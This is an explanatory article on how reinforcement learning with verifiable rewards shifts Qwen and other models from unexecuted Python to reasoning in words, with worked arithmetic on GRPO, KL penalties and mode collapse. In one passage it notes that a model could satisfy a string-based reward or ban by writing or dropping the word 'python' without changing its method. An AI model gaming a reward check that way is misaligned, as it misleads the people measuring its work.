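# Why reinforcement learning can turn a language model's reasoning from code into ordinary language, and what that implies for language-of-thought theories

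## What does it mean for a language model to reason in code or in words?

A language model can work through a mathematics problem in sentences and equations, or it can write a computer program. Some models write a program and then write its result without running it. Reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards correct answers, changes how often a model uses each form. During this training, several models largely switch from code to words, while others shift towards code.

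Philosophers might care because of the language of thought hypothesis, an old proposal that thinking takes place in an inner language with its own symbols and grammar. When a system's written reasoning changes from a formal language to English, this raises the question of how much the form of the writing can reveal about the form of the processing that produced it.

### Pretraining and the chain of thought

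A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. Developers first train the network on a large body of text, adjusting its parameters to make the token that actually came next more probable. This stage is called pretraining, and the resulting model, before any tuning for a task, is called a base model. To generate text, software draws one token from the model's probabilities, adds it to the input and repeats.

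A language model's chain of thought is the text it writes between a question and its final answer. Each token the model writes becomes part of its input, so later steps can use earlier results. A model that has written "36 + 81 = 117" can continue from 117 instead of having to get from the question to the answer in a single prediction. Some researchers use the term only for reasoning in words, but in its broader sense it also covers reasoning in code.

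Much of the research on code and words concerns one base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which Alibaba released in 2024 with about seven billion parameters. *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a mathematical training corpus of more than a trillion tokens from web pages, books, encyclopedias, exam questions, code, and problems that an earlier model wrote. It doesn't give the proportions, but *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) does for a comparable model. Code from GitHub made up 20% of that model's training text, and a collection of specifically mathematical code made up another 4%. Such mixtures are still common. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) lists code repositories, textbooks and research papers among the sources of a newer mathematics corpus.

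The same question can have several plausible continuations in a model's training data. A textbook follows a geometry question with equations, while a programmer's notebook follows it with code and the code's output. A base model learns to predict both, and the wording of the question affects which is more likely.

In *Spurious Rewards*, a study of what reinforcement learning changes in such models, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) asked Qwen2.5-Math-7B to convert 999 to base six, and it wrote a Python program. When they presented the same problem as a story about 999 objects and a numeral system with only the digits 0 to 5, it answered in words and arithmetic, without code. The same thing happened with two other numbers. They suspect that the plain wording resembles training problems that came with code solutions, while the story does not. A few examples cannot establish that, but they show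 that whether the model uses code or words depends on more than the mathematics of the problem.

### A program that nothing runs

One example from the same study shows the behaviour in full. The question asks for the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3), in simplest radical form. Qwen2.5-Math-7B begins with the distance formula and substitutes the coordinates. It then announces that it will compute the result using Python, and writes a short program that stores the coordinates, takes the differences, squares and adds them, and prints the square root. Below the program comes a line labelled as output: 10.816653826391969. The model rounds this to 10.82, returns to the formula, and simplifies:

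$$\sqrt{(-6)^2 + 9^2} = \sqrt{36+81} = \sqrt{117} = \sqrt{9\cdot 13} = 3\sqrt{13}$$

The final answer, 3√13, is correct.

The model had no interpreter to run the program. It generated both the program and the "output" below it token by token, and the output is its prediction of what such a program would print. The prediction is correct to sixteen significant digits, which is remarkable without a tool for calculation. But it contributes little to the solution, because the radical form comes from the algebra below it, not from the decimal.

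Such predictions can be wrong. When converting 999 to base six, the model wrote a program for the standard method of repeated division, then gave its output as 4323. A real interpreter running a correct version of that program would have printed 4343, because the remainders are 3, 4, 3 and 4, and they are read backwards.

### Executed code, unexecuted code and ordinary sentences

Shao and colleagues call this behaviour code reasoning and define it as reasoning in code without executing the code. It is easy to confuse with tool-integrated reasoning because the two can look identical in writing, but in tool-integrated reasoning, software runs the model's program in a real interpreter and returns the result to the model's input.

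| Form | What the model writes | Where the computed result comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Code reasoning | A program and its supposed output | The model's own prediction |
| Tool-integrated reasoning | A program, usually with explanation around it | A real interpreter |
| Natural-language reasoning | Sentences, equations and arithmetic | The model's own prediction |

Yang and colleagues treat working with an interpreter as a separate skill, with its own training data and prompt. This prompt asks the model to combine natural language with programs, while the ordinary prompt asks it to reason step by step. When they applied reinforcement learning to this skill, they masked the interpreter's output so that training acted only on tokens the model had written. In code reasoning, the model writes the supposed output itself, so there is nothing to mask, and training acts on that output like any other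 part of the answer.

Running the code also makes a practical difference. The tuned model in *DeepSeekMath* solved 46.8% of the problems in MATH, a standard set of competition questions, without tools, and 57.4% when it could run programs. Findings about models that run the code they write therefore do not carry over to models that only write it.

Reasoning is called "natural language" here when it contains no program code, even if it includes formal notation. In the story version of the base-six problem, the model divides 999 by 216, carries the remainder down through the smaller powers of six, and checks its answer by writing out 4 × 6³ + 3 × 6² + 4 × 6 + 3 = 999. Much of that is formal notation with strict rules. So when the model switches from code to words, it switches from Python to English mixed with algebra, not from formal symbols to plain prose.

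The count of code reasoning is also rougher than the definition. Shao and colleagues classified an answer as code if it contained the string "python". By that test, Qwen2.5-Math-7B used code in 65.0% of its answers to MATH-500, a selection of 500 MATH problems, before any reinforcement learning. When they asked the model for 998 in base six, it did all the divisions in ordinary arithmetic, reached 4342, converted it back to 998 as a check, and only then added a program "to ensure the accuracy". That answer counts as code even though the model had already solved the problem in words.

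### Training on checked answers

The training behind the change of form is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on tuning open language models, introduced the name for a method that earlier researchers had already applied to mathematics. It runs as a loop:

1. The current model writes several answers to a question.
2. A small program, the checker, extracts the final result from each answer and compares it with the known solution. A match earns a reward of 1, anything else 0.
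3. An update changes the model's parameters so that the answers that scored well become more probable.
4. The changed model writes the next batch, and the loop starts again.

In on-policy sampling, the model trains only on answers it has just produced, so a form of reasoning it never writes can never earn a reward. The checker scores only the final result. It gives 3√13 the same reward whether Python or algebra came before it, so any pressure for or against code must be indirect.

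The quantity that the training tries to maximise is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[v(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\big\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a question, $y$ is an answer, and $v(x,y)$ is the checker's reward. The model in training, $\pi_\theta$, is treated as a probability distribution over answers, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before training. The first term is the average reward. The second is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution has moved from another and is zero when they are the same. The strength of this penalty is set by $\beta$.

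Suppose the original model writes code with probability 0.65 and words with probability 0.35 on every question, and training changes these to 0.10 and 0.90 without changing how it answers within each form. The divergence is 0.10 × ln(0.10/0.65) + 0.90 × ln(0.90/0.35), or about 0.66. With $\beta$ = 0.05, the penalty is 0.033, so even this large change of style improves the training objective if it raises accuracy by more than about 3.3 percentage points.

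In practice the penalty is often even weaker. Yang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.001. Shao and colleagues set it to zero, partly because other researchers had reported better results without the penalty and partly to avoid complicating their analysis. As a result, no term in their objective kept the model close to its original mixture of code and words.

Both teams used the same algorithm to pursue the objective, group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which first appeared in *DeepSeekMath*. An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network to estimate how well an answer ought to score. GRPO does without that network and compares each answer with the others that the model wrote for the same question. If a group of $G$ answers earns rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, the advantage of answer $i$ is

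$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose 4 of 16 answers are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the correct answers and lowers the probability of those in the wrong ones, with a clipping term limiting the change at each step. If all 16 answers are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Yang and colleagues kept only questions that models had answered correctly in 2 to 5 of 8 attempts, which removes most such cases.

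Every token in an answer receives the same advantage. This matters for the choice between code and words because the algorithm reinforces every part of a correct answer, whether or not that part made it correct. If the solution to the distance problem came up in training, the reward for 3√13 would strengthen the Python and its supposed output as much as the line of algebra that produced the radical.

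### One attempt or several

Researchers usually report the results of RLVR as pass@1, the chance that a single sampled answer is correct, averaged over the questions in a test. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a question with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

so a question with $p$ = 0.2 has a pass@1 of 20% and a pass@8 of about 83%. Average@8, which Shao and colleagues report for some harder tests, is a different quantity from pass@8. It is the mean accuracy over eight attempts, and so a steadier estimate of pass@1.

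Pass@1 and pass@8 can rank models in opposite orders. Suppose a test has two questions. Model A always solves one and never the other, so it scores 50% on both measures. Model B solves each question with probability 0.4 on each try, so it scores 40% on pass@1 but about 98% on pass@8. Training that turned B into A would raise pass@1, but the model would lose a question it could previously solve within a few tries.

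## Which models gave up code during training, and which used more of it?

Whether a model moves from code to words depends on the model and on what the training rewards. When rewarded for correct answers, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and its general-purpose relative Qwen2.5-7B both write less code than before. When the rewards have little to do with correctness, Qwen2.5-Math-7B writes more code. Meta's Llama models wrote almost no code on the same kinds of problem before training, so they had little code to lose.

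### SimpleRL and a rerun

In January 2025, Zeng, Huang and colleagues described SimpleRL, which applied the kind of reinforcement learning behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They trained the smaller model with PPO on 8,000 problems from MATH, checking only the final answers. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 52.4% to 77.2%.

The model's answers first became shorter during this training and then longer. Zeng and colleagues attribute the early drop to a loss of code. The base model tended to write both language and code in the same answer, which made it long, and training quickly discouraged this. The answers then grew steadily, and the model began to go back over its own reasoning. Length is only indirect evidence that the model wrote less code, since an answer can also get shorter by losing sentences.

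SparkJiao (2025), a reader who trained the same base model with GRPO instead of PPO, reported a different result in *PoT style response?*, a question on the project's GitHub page. Most of the resulting answers were still in "program-of-thought" style, which means they worked through a program. In one of the two sample answers, the model finds the sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100 by grouping the terms into fifty pairs worth −1 each, gets −50, and only then writes a program to check the result.

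The other sample shows how unexecuted code can lead to a wrong answer. The question asks for the image of 2 + √2 − (3 + 3√2)i after a counter-clockwise rotation by π/4 around the point 2 − 3i. The program is sound, and a real interpreter would have returned the correct value. The model predicts a different output, simplifies that without a mistake, and arrives at 3 + 4i. The correct answer is

$$(\sqrt2-3\sqrt2\,i)\cdot\frac{1+i}{\sqrt2}+(2-3i)=(4-2i)+(2-3i)=6-5i$$

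A member of the SimpleRL team replied that they had seen something similar, and quoted their own passage about code disappearing early. The reply doesn't explain why code persisted in the rerun. SparkJiao doesn't report how long the run was or how many answers contained code. The model may have been gradually giving up code, or code may have persisted because of the change of algorithm.

### Ten models and five rewards

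Shao and colleagues posted a study that counted the use of code in June 2025, revised it in February 2026 and presented it at ICML 2026, a large machine-learning conference. They trained ten models. Four are from the Qwen2.5 series: a mathematical and a general-purpose model, each in versions with 7 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. Four are Llama models, in two sizes, each with and without tuning to follow instructions. The other two are OLMo2-7B, which has public training data, and OLMo2-7B-SFT, a version that its developers tuned on example answers.

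All ten trained on DeepScaleR, a collection of about 40,000 mathematics problems, and wrote 16 answers to each question. The researchers kept the rest of the set-up constant and varied the reward:

| Reward | What earns a 1 |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | The final result matches the known solution |
| Majority vote | The final result matches the most common of 64 answers that the model gave before training |
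| Format | The answer contains a non-empty box for the final result, whatever is in it |
| Incorrect | The final result matches a majority answer known to be wrong |
| Random | A coin toss comes up heads |

For the incorrect reward, the researchers trained only on questions where the majority answer was wrong. They call the incorrect and random rewards spurious, and the majority-vote and format rewards weak because these still carry some useful information.

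### How much code the models wrote before training

Before any of this training, four of the ten models used code on MATH-500. The other six, including all the Llama models, never did.

| Model | Answers with code | Accuracy with code | Accuracy without code | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 60.9% | 28.0% | 49.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.6% | 52.6% | 17.2% | 36.2% |
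| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 39.9% | 61.5% | 41.6% |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0% | 21.0% | 40.0% | 21.4% |

The first version of the paper gives Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy without code as 35.0% in one place and 28.0% in another. Only 28.0% fits the overall score of 49.4%, since 0.65 × 60.9 + 0.35 × 28.0 = 49.4. Using 35.0 would give 51.8.

The two mathematical models did much better on the questions they answered with code. Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo2-7B-SFT wrote code almost all the time and did worse with it than without it, but their scores without code are based on few answers. Qwen2.5-7B answered 39 of the 500 questions without code and got 24 right. OLMo2-7B-SFT answered 10 without code and got 4 right, so one more or one fewer correct answer would have changed its score by ten points. Qwen2.5-7B may also have tended to use words on easier questions, which would make its reasoning in words look better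 than it is.

### More code with weak rewards, less with correct answers

The share of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers with code rose from 65% to around 90% within the first 15 training steps under the majority-vote, format and incorrect rewards. It rose more slowly under the random reward, but peaked at 95.6%. Shao and colleagues attribute the random reward's effect to a bias in GRPO's clipping term, which favours whatever the model already tends to write.

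The correct-answer reward also sharply raised the share of answers that used code at first, but the share then fell. By step 150 the model used code in 237 of its 500 answers, fewer than before training.

| Reward | Answers with code at step 150 | Accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 65.0% | 49.4% |
| Correct answer | 47.4% | 78.2% |
| Majority vote | 72.4% | 76.4% |
| Incorrect | 86.0% | 73.6% |
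| Random | 82.0% | 65.0% |
| Format | 93.2% | 71.4% |

The abstract of the revised version reports that the share of code rose from 65 percent to over 90 percent with spurious rewards. At step 150, though, the share was below 90 percent in both spurious-reward runs and above it only in the format-reward run. The majority-vote run, whose labels are often correct, came within two points of the correct-answer run in accuracy, and its share of code had already dropped well below the early peak.

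Zeng and colleagues saw code disappear early, while Shao and colleagues saw it rise before it fell. The two teams used different algorithms and different training problems, and either could affect the timing. Both found that training on correct answers eventually moves this model away from code. SparkJiao's run, which used GRPO as Shao and colleagues did, would fit the early rise they saw, but only if it was short. In *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025) also worked with Qwen2.5-Math models and describe a similar tendency for RLVR to concentrate a model on a single reasoning strategy.

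### Where the extra correct answers came from

The correct-answer run raised accuracy and lowered the share of code, so it is tempting to conclude that giving up code made the model more accurate. Shao and colleagues provide the numbers to check this. They sorted the 500 test questions by the form of the model's answer before training and at step 150, and reported the accuracy of each group. Converted into numbers of answers, their percentages give:

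| Form before → after | Questions | Correct before | Correct after | Extra correct answers | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code → code | 165 | 105 (63.6%) | 119 (72.1%) | 14 | 10% |
| Code → words | 160 | 93 (58.1%) | 125 (78.1%) | 32 | 22% |
| Words → code | 72 | 20 (27.8%) | 56 (77.8%) | 36 | 25% |
| Words → words | 103 | 29 (28.2%) | 91 (88.3%) | 62 | 43% |
| All | 500 | 247 (49.4%) | 391 (78.2%) | 144 | 100% |

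Questions that the model switched from code to words accounted for only 32 of the 144 extra correct answers. Questions that it answered in words both times accounted for almost twice as many. The overall share of code also hides changes in both directions, since the model stopped using code on 160 questions and started using it on 72.

The biggest change was the model's improvement at answering in words. Before training, it got 28.0% of its answers right without code and 60.9% with code. By step 150, it was more accurate without code (216 of 263 answers right, or 82.1%) than with it (175 of 237, or 73.8%).

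Changing form probably accounts for only some of the 32 extra correct answers, because the model's accuracy also rose by 8.5 points on the questions where it kept to code. If the 160 questions that moved to words would have improved by as much in code, 14 of the 32 would have come anyway, leaving about 18. This estimate is rough, since nobody assigned the questions to the groups at random. The gain on questions that moved into code calls for the same caution, because accuracy rose by 50 points on those questions but by 60 on the ones that stayed in words.

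With the format reward, by contrast, the model answered 110 more questions correctly, and 83 of these gains came from questions where it switched from words to code. Averaged over the rewards, such questions accounted for 58.3% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gain and 78.7% of the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's. So the same base model can improve by writing more code under one reward and by getting better at reasoning in words under another.

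### Qwen2.5-7B moves to words

The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B abandoned code most clearly, using less of it under the correct-answer, majority-vote and incorrect rewards. Averaged over the rewards that changed its form of reasoning, its accuracy rose by 30.6 points, and 93.9% of that gain came from questions where it switched from code to words. OLMo2-7B-SFT also used less code under the correct-answer and majority-vote rewards, but not under the incorrect reward.

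The 93.9% includes every improvement on a question where the model's reasoning changed form, whatever caused the improvement, so it isn't the share of improvements caused by the change. The model had used code on 461 of the 500 questions, so nearly any gain after it switched to words would fall into this group.

If Qwen2.5-7B had switched to words on every question and kept the 61.5% accuracy it had on the few questions it answered in words before training, its overall score would have risen from 41.6% to 61.5%, or about 20 points. That is two thirds of the average gain, so the remaining third would have to come from better reasoning in words. If those few questions were easier than average, the switch explains even less of the gain.

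In *Mirage or Method?*, a second team (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured the same model, Qwen2.5-7B. They trained it for 300 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that selects groups of answers with differing rewards. They also used DeepScaleR for mathematics, and in separate runs trained the model on logic puzzles from the SynLogic collection.

| Reward | Code use, MATH-500 | Accuracy, MATH-500 | Code use, SynLogic | Accuracy, SynLogic |
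|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 89.1% | 40.8% | 57.3% | 1.5% |
| Correct answer | 12.4% | 71.0% | 21.7% | 42.6% |
| Incorrect | 28.1% | 57.0% | 28.3% | 0.0% |
| Random | 94.2% | 57.5% | 48.2% | 10.2% |
| Format | 96.7% | 55.3% | 50.7% | 1.5% |

On mathematics, the results agree with those of Shao and colleagues about which rewards reduce the use of code. The correct-answer reward nearly eliminates it, and the incorrect-answer reward cuts it by more than two thirds. With the random and format rewards, this model writes slightly more code than before.

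But giving up code doesn't fully explain why Qwen2.5-7B improves. It scored 57.0% with the incorrect reward, using code in 28.1% of its answers, and 57.5% with the random reward, using code in 94.2%. The model can therefore improve considerably while still writing code in nearly every answer. The further 14 points it gained with the correct-answer reward also need some explanation besides the form of the answers.

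Code use and accuracy are even more clearly separate on the logic puzzles. Under the incorrect reward, code use halved, and the model went from solving very few puzzles to solving none. Wu and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two other kinds of logic task. It used no code before training and almost none after, but its accuracy on one of them rose by 15.6 points with the correct-answer reward. A model can evidently improve through this training without switching between code and words.

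### Forcing and forbidding Python

Shao and colleagues also intervened directly, because comparing answers that happen to contain code with answers that don't cannot show what the code contributes. In one experiment, they did no training and made each model begin its answer with "Let's solve this using Python."

Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 49.4% to 64.4%, and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's rose from 36.2% to 60.4%. Qwen2.5-1.5B, which never wrote code unprompted, went from 3.0% to 13.0%. The other models became less accurate. For example, Llama3.1-8B-Instruct dropped from 36.8% to 15.2%, and Qwen2.5-7B dropped from 41.6% to 22.2%.

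Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 15.0 points, about what one would expect if code itself helps. If it had answered every question with code, at its usual 60.9% accuracy for such answers, it would have gained 11.5 points.

Qwen2.5-7B's drop in accuracy is harder to attribute to code. The model already used code in 92.2% of its answers, and only 24 of its correct answers were in words. If the forced opening had made all 24 wrong, accuracy would have fallen by 4.8 points, but it fell by 19.4. Most of the drop must therefore have come from questions the model would have answered with code anyway, so the experiment changed more than the amount of code. Starting with Python may be worse for the model than explaining the problem first and writing a program later.

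In another experiment, the researchers encouraged code by rewarding any answer that contained the string "python", correct or not. Within 20 training steps, Qwen2.5-Math-7B produced the string in more than 99% of its answers. Accuracy rose for the two Qwen2.5-Math models by at least as much as it had with the forced opening, but the other models improved little.

They also tried forbidding it, by combining an existing reward with the condition that the answer must not contain "python". This gave mixed results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

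- With the format reward, the ban removed the improvement altogether.
- With the incorrect reward, the model gained as much on MATH-500 as it had without the ban, though less on harder tests.
- With the correct-answer reward, the model still improved.

So code seems to account for the gain from the format reward, but it cannot be the only source of improvement, because banning code often helped the models that were bad at it. OLMo2-7B-SFT got worse when Shao and colleagues trained it on the format or incorrect reward alone. When they added the ban, it gained 8.9 points with the format reward and 5.5 with the incorrect reward.

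A rival explanation for the benefit of code is that it stops the model from repeating itself. Qwen2.5-Math models are prone to repetitive output, and their answers with code often avoid it. When Shao and colleagues rewarded answers only for not repeating any string more than ten times, both Qwen2.5-Math models improved, so forcing code might also work partly by reducing repetition.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B's starting score is also unusually easy to raise. When Shao and colleagues used "Lorem ipsum" placeholder text as a prompt, accuracy rose from 49.4% to 68.8%, a larger gain than the Python opening produced. They note that other random passages don't always have this effect. Still, a 15-point jump after a change of prompt is weak evidence about the particular words in the prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores reported in a set of papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official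 releases and standardised evaluations to expose discrepancies.

### Counting the string "python"

All the counts and interventions in Shao and colleagues' study depend on the string "python". A program in a block without that label counts as natural language, and a sentence that merely mentions Python counts as code. This matters most in the experiments that based the reward on the string, because a model can satisfy the ban by dropping the label and keeping the program, or earn the Python reward just by writing the word.

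Small variations in the model's output can also move questions from one group to another. The evaluation took one answer per question at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most probable next token. This should in principle give the same answer every time, but according to the instructions for the researchers' code, the output can vary with the type of processor and the number of questions it handles at once. This variation alone may explain why the answers to some of the 232 questions changed form under the correct-answer reward. Collecting several answers per question would show how often the model uses each form on that question, and how much this changes with training.

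The string test also ignores what a program is for, as with the conversion of 998 to base six. If training removed the final check from SparkJiao's alternating sum, the answer would be counted as words instead of code, even though the solution was the same. A fall like the one from 89.1% to 12.4% in Wu and colleagues' run is still a real change in what the model writes, but it may exaggerate how often the model has changed its method of solving the problem. To separate the two, someone would have to check whether the result first appears above or below the program in the answers from before training.

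## Why would rewarding correct answers drive out code?

The checker scores only the final result, so the simplest way for the reward to change how often a model uses code is through accuracy. If the model is right more often when it reasons in words than in code, reasoning in words earns the reward more often, and training makes it more likely.

### A model with two styles

Suppose a model answers every question in one of two styles. It writes code with probability $p$ and words with probability $1-p$, and its answers are correct with probability $a_c$ in code and $a_w$ in words. Its average reward is

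$$J = p\,a_c + (1-p)\,a_w$$

Training changes $p$ by changing the model's parameters. Let a single number $s$ stand for the parameters that affect the choice of style, with $p=\sigma(s)=1/(1+e^{-s})$, so that any value of $s$ gives a probability between 0 and 1. The derivative of $\sigma$ is $p(1-p)$, which gives

$$\frac{dJ}{ds} = p(1-p)\,(a_c-a_w)$$

Training moves $s$ in whichever direction raises $J$. Since $p(1-p)$ is always positive, the direction depends only on which style is more accurate, while $p(1-p)$ affects the speed. This factor is 0.25 when the model uses both styles equally and about 0.05 when it uses code in 5% of its answers. Training is slower when code is rare because there are fewer chances to compare the two styles.

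Before reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B used code in 92.2% of its answers and was right 39.9% of the time in code and 61.5% in words. The formula gives an average reward of 41.6%, which matches the measured value, but this only confirms the arithmetic, since any average can be split this way. The formula's prediction comes from the slope, which is 0.922 × 0.078 × (0.399 − 0.615), or about −0.016. Because the slope is negative, the model should write less code as it trains, and it did.

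For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the slope changes sign during training. Before training, the model was right more often in code (60.9%, against 28.0% in words), and the slope was about +0.075. By step 150 it was right more often in words (82.1%, against 73.8% in code), and the slope was about −0.021. This fits what Shao and colleagues observed, which was that code use rose and later fell. The rise is weaker evidence than the fall, because code use also rose at first when they rewarded incorrect answers or formatting alone. The two-style model takes the accuracies as given, so it cannot explain why training improved the model's answers in words much more than its answers in code.

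*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) covers the more general case of a model that mixes any number of fixed ways of answering. There too, training suppresses the ones that earn less reward than the best.

### When the wrong style looks better

Each of these accuracies comes only from the questions on which the model happened to choose that style. If a model tends to write code on easy questions, code will look better than it is. A made-up test with one easy and one hard question shows how far this can go:

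| Question | Answers in code | Accuracy in code | Accuracy in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 80% | 90% |
| Hard | 10% | 20% | 30% |

Answers in words score ten percentage points higher than answers in code on both questions. The correct calculation finds the slope on each question and then averages, which gives 0.09 × (−0.10) = −0.009 and predicts less code. Using the overall scores instead would give a slope of +0.095 and predict more code, because code scores 74% overall and words 36%. Code has the higher overall score because most of the code answers are to the easy question, while most of the answers in words are to the hard one.

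For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the later results suggest that something other than the difficulty of the questions held back its early answers in words. By step 150, the model correctly answered 147 of the 175 questions it had first answered in words (84%) and 244 of the 325 it had first answered in code (75%). The questions it had first answered in words were, if anything, easier for the trained model.

### Two models that moved almost entirely to words

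Nguyen and colleagues, whose study appeared in October 2025, compared the styles on the same questions. They describe the base model's answers to a question $x$ as a mixture:

$$\pi_b(y\mid x)=\alpha(x)\,\pi_{\text{code}}(y\mid x)+(1-\alpha(x))\,\pi_{\text{lang}}(y\mid x)$$

Here $\alpha(x)$ is the share of answers to question $x$ that are in code, and the two distributions on the right cover answers with and without the string "python". The researchers sampled 144 answers to each question, calculated each style's accuracy on that question, and averaged the results over the questions. This largely keeps differences in question difficulty from distorting the comparison, although the estimate of a style's accuracy is poor on questions where that style rarely appears.

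Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B were trained with GRPO for 500 steps on DeepScaleR, with eight answers to each question and no KL penalty. During training, the models used steadily less code and ended up reasoning almost entirely in words.

Before training, reasoning in words was more accurate than reasoning in code on the training questions, on MATH-500, and on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a harder competition. The two-style model therefore predicts the steady decline in the use of code. Code was more accurate only on Minerva, a benchmark of quantitative problems, but the models stopped using it there too.

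The reward in these runs depended on whether the answer was boxed as well as whether it was correct. A correct boxed answer earned 1, a wrong boxed answer earned −0.5, and an answer without a box earned −1. Suppose two styles each give a correct boxed answer half the time, but one always uses a box and the other leaves it out 20% of the time. The first style earns an average of 0.25 and the second earns 0.15. This rule could therefore drive out a style that often fails to reach a boxed answer, even if it is right just as often overall.

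### Why the likelier of two correct answers wins

The two-style model predicts no change when code and words are equally accurate. Nguyen and colleagues describe another effect, arising from on-policy sampling, that favours one correct answer over another even though both earn the same reward.

Suppose a model has several possible answers to a question, with a score $z_i$ for each. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

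$$\pi_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If answer $i$ earns reward $r_i$ and the average reward is $J=\sum_j \pi_j r_j$, then the slope of $J$ with respect to each score is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_i}=\pi_i\,(r_i-J)$$

The factor $\pi_i$ is there because the model trains on its own samples, in which a likelier answer appears more often and so receives more updates. For two correct answers, both with a reward of 1, the ratio of their probabilities changes at the rate

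$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_2}=(\pi_1-\pi_2)(1-J)$$

So if the first answer is more likely, its lead grows while the model still gives some wrong answers. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives the same feedback loop for reinforcement learning in general.

Suppose a model gives a correct answer in words 40% of the time, a correct answer in code 20% of the time, and a wrong answer otherwise. The average reward is 0.6, so the slopes are 0.16 for words, 0.08 for code and −0.24 for the wrong answer. Adding these to the scores, and then continuing in small steps, gives:

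| Stage | Correct, in words | Correct, in code | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| After one update | 46.9% | 21.7% | 31.4% |
| When 2% are wrong | 84% | 14% | 2% |

At first, both correct answers gain probability at the expense of the wrong one. Later, the answer in words also gains at the expense of the answer in code, even though both are correct, and it goes from twice as likely as the code to six times as likely.

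Ordinary supervised training on one copy of each correct answer has the opposite effect. Its slopes are $1-2\pi_i$, or 0.2 for words and 0.6 for code, so it raises code, the rarer answer, more. Nguyen and colleagues tested this difference in a small simulation with 50 possible actions, two of them correct. Starting from an uneven distribution, supervised training gave the two correct actions equal probabilities within ten updates. REINFORCE, a basic on-policy algorithm, increasingly favoured the more likely one.

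GRPO adds a practical difficulty because it compares only a handful of answers to each question. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that a correct solution may never be sampled if its probability is well below 1/N, where N is the number of answers drawn. The solution then gets no reward, and its probability falls as the probability of other answers rises. If code makes up 5% of a model's answers to a question, a group of eight answers contains no code about 66% of the time.

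Rewarding correct answers can leave a model with more than one way of reasoning. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) grouped models' answers to 50 training questions by structure and found that RLVR had reduced them to a small set of rigid patterns. A model could in principle keep code as one of these patterns.

### Accuracy against popularity

The two explanations can make opposite predictions. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B gave 184 correct answers in code on MATH-500 and only 24 in words. It moved to words during training, as the two-style model predicts. If training always favored the more likely kind of correct answer, Qwen2.5-7B should have settled on code.

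The explanations differ in how they treat wrong answers. In the softmax example, the wrong answer has its own score, so lowering that score doesn't discourage correct code. In the two-style model, correct and incorrect programs depend on the same decision to write code, so penalizing a failed program also discourages correct ones. A real language model is probably closer to the two-style model, because the same few tokens can begin a correct program or an incorrect one.

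The more likely style also failed to stay ahead in Shao and colleagues' run with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Before training, 198 correct answers used code and 49 used words, but by step 150, 175 used code and 216 used words. The advantage code had from being more common was evidently too small to preserve its lead. However, these totals combine many questions, while the softmax argument applies to each question separately, so words may already have been the more likely correct style on some of them.

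On-policy sampling therefore does more to explain why a style disappears so completely than to explain which style survives. Once reasoning in words is both more accurate and more common than reasoning in code, both advantages increase its use further.

### How training on one question changes the answers to another

The models in Nguyen and colleagues' study gave up code even on Minerva, where it had been more accurate, instead of learning to use words and code where each worked best. The study's explanation is that a model uses the same parameters for every question, so an update that makes words more likely on an algebra question can also make them more likely on a physics question.

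They measure this with a first-order approximation. If the model trains on answer $y$ to question $x$, the probability of another answer $y'$ to another question $x'$ changes by

$$\Delta\log\pi(y'\mid x')\approx \eta\,A(x,y)\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y\mid x)\cdot\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y'\mid x')$$

$\eta$ is the size of the update and $A$ is the advantage. The last part multiplies two gradients, each pointing in the direction in parameter space that would make its answer more probable. Rewarding one answer raises the other's probability if the gradients point in similar directions, and lowers it if they point in opposing directions. Nguyen and colleagues call it negative interference when the answer that becomes less probable is correct.

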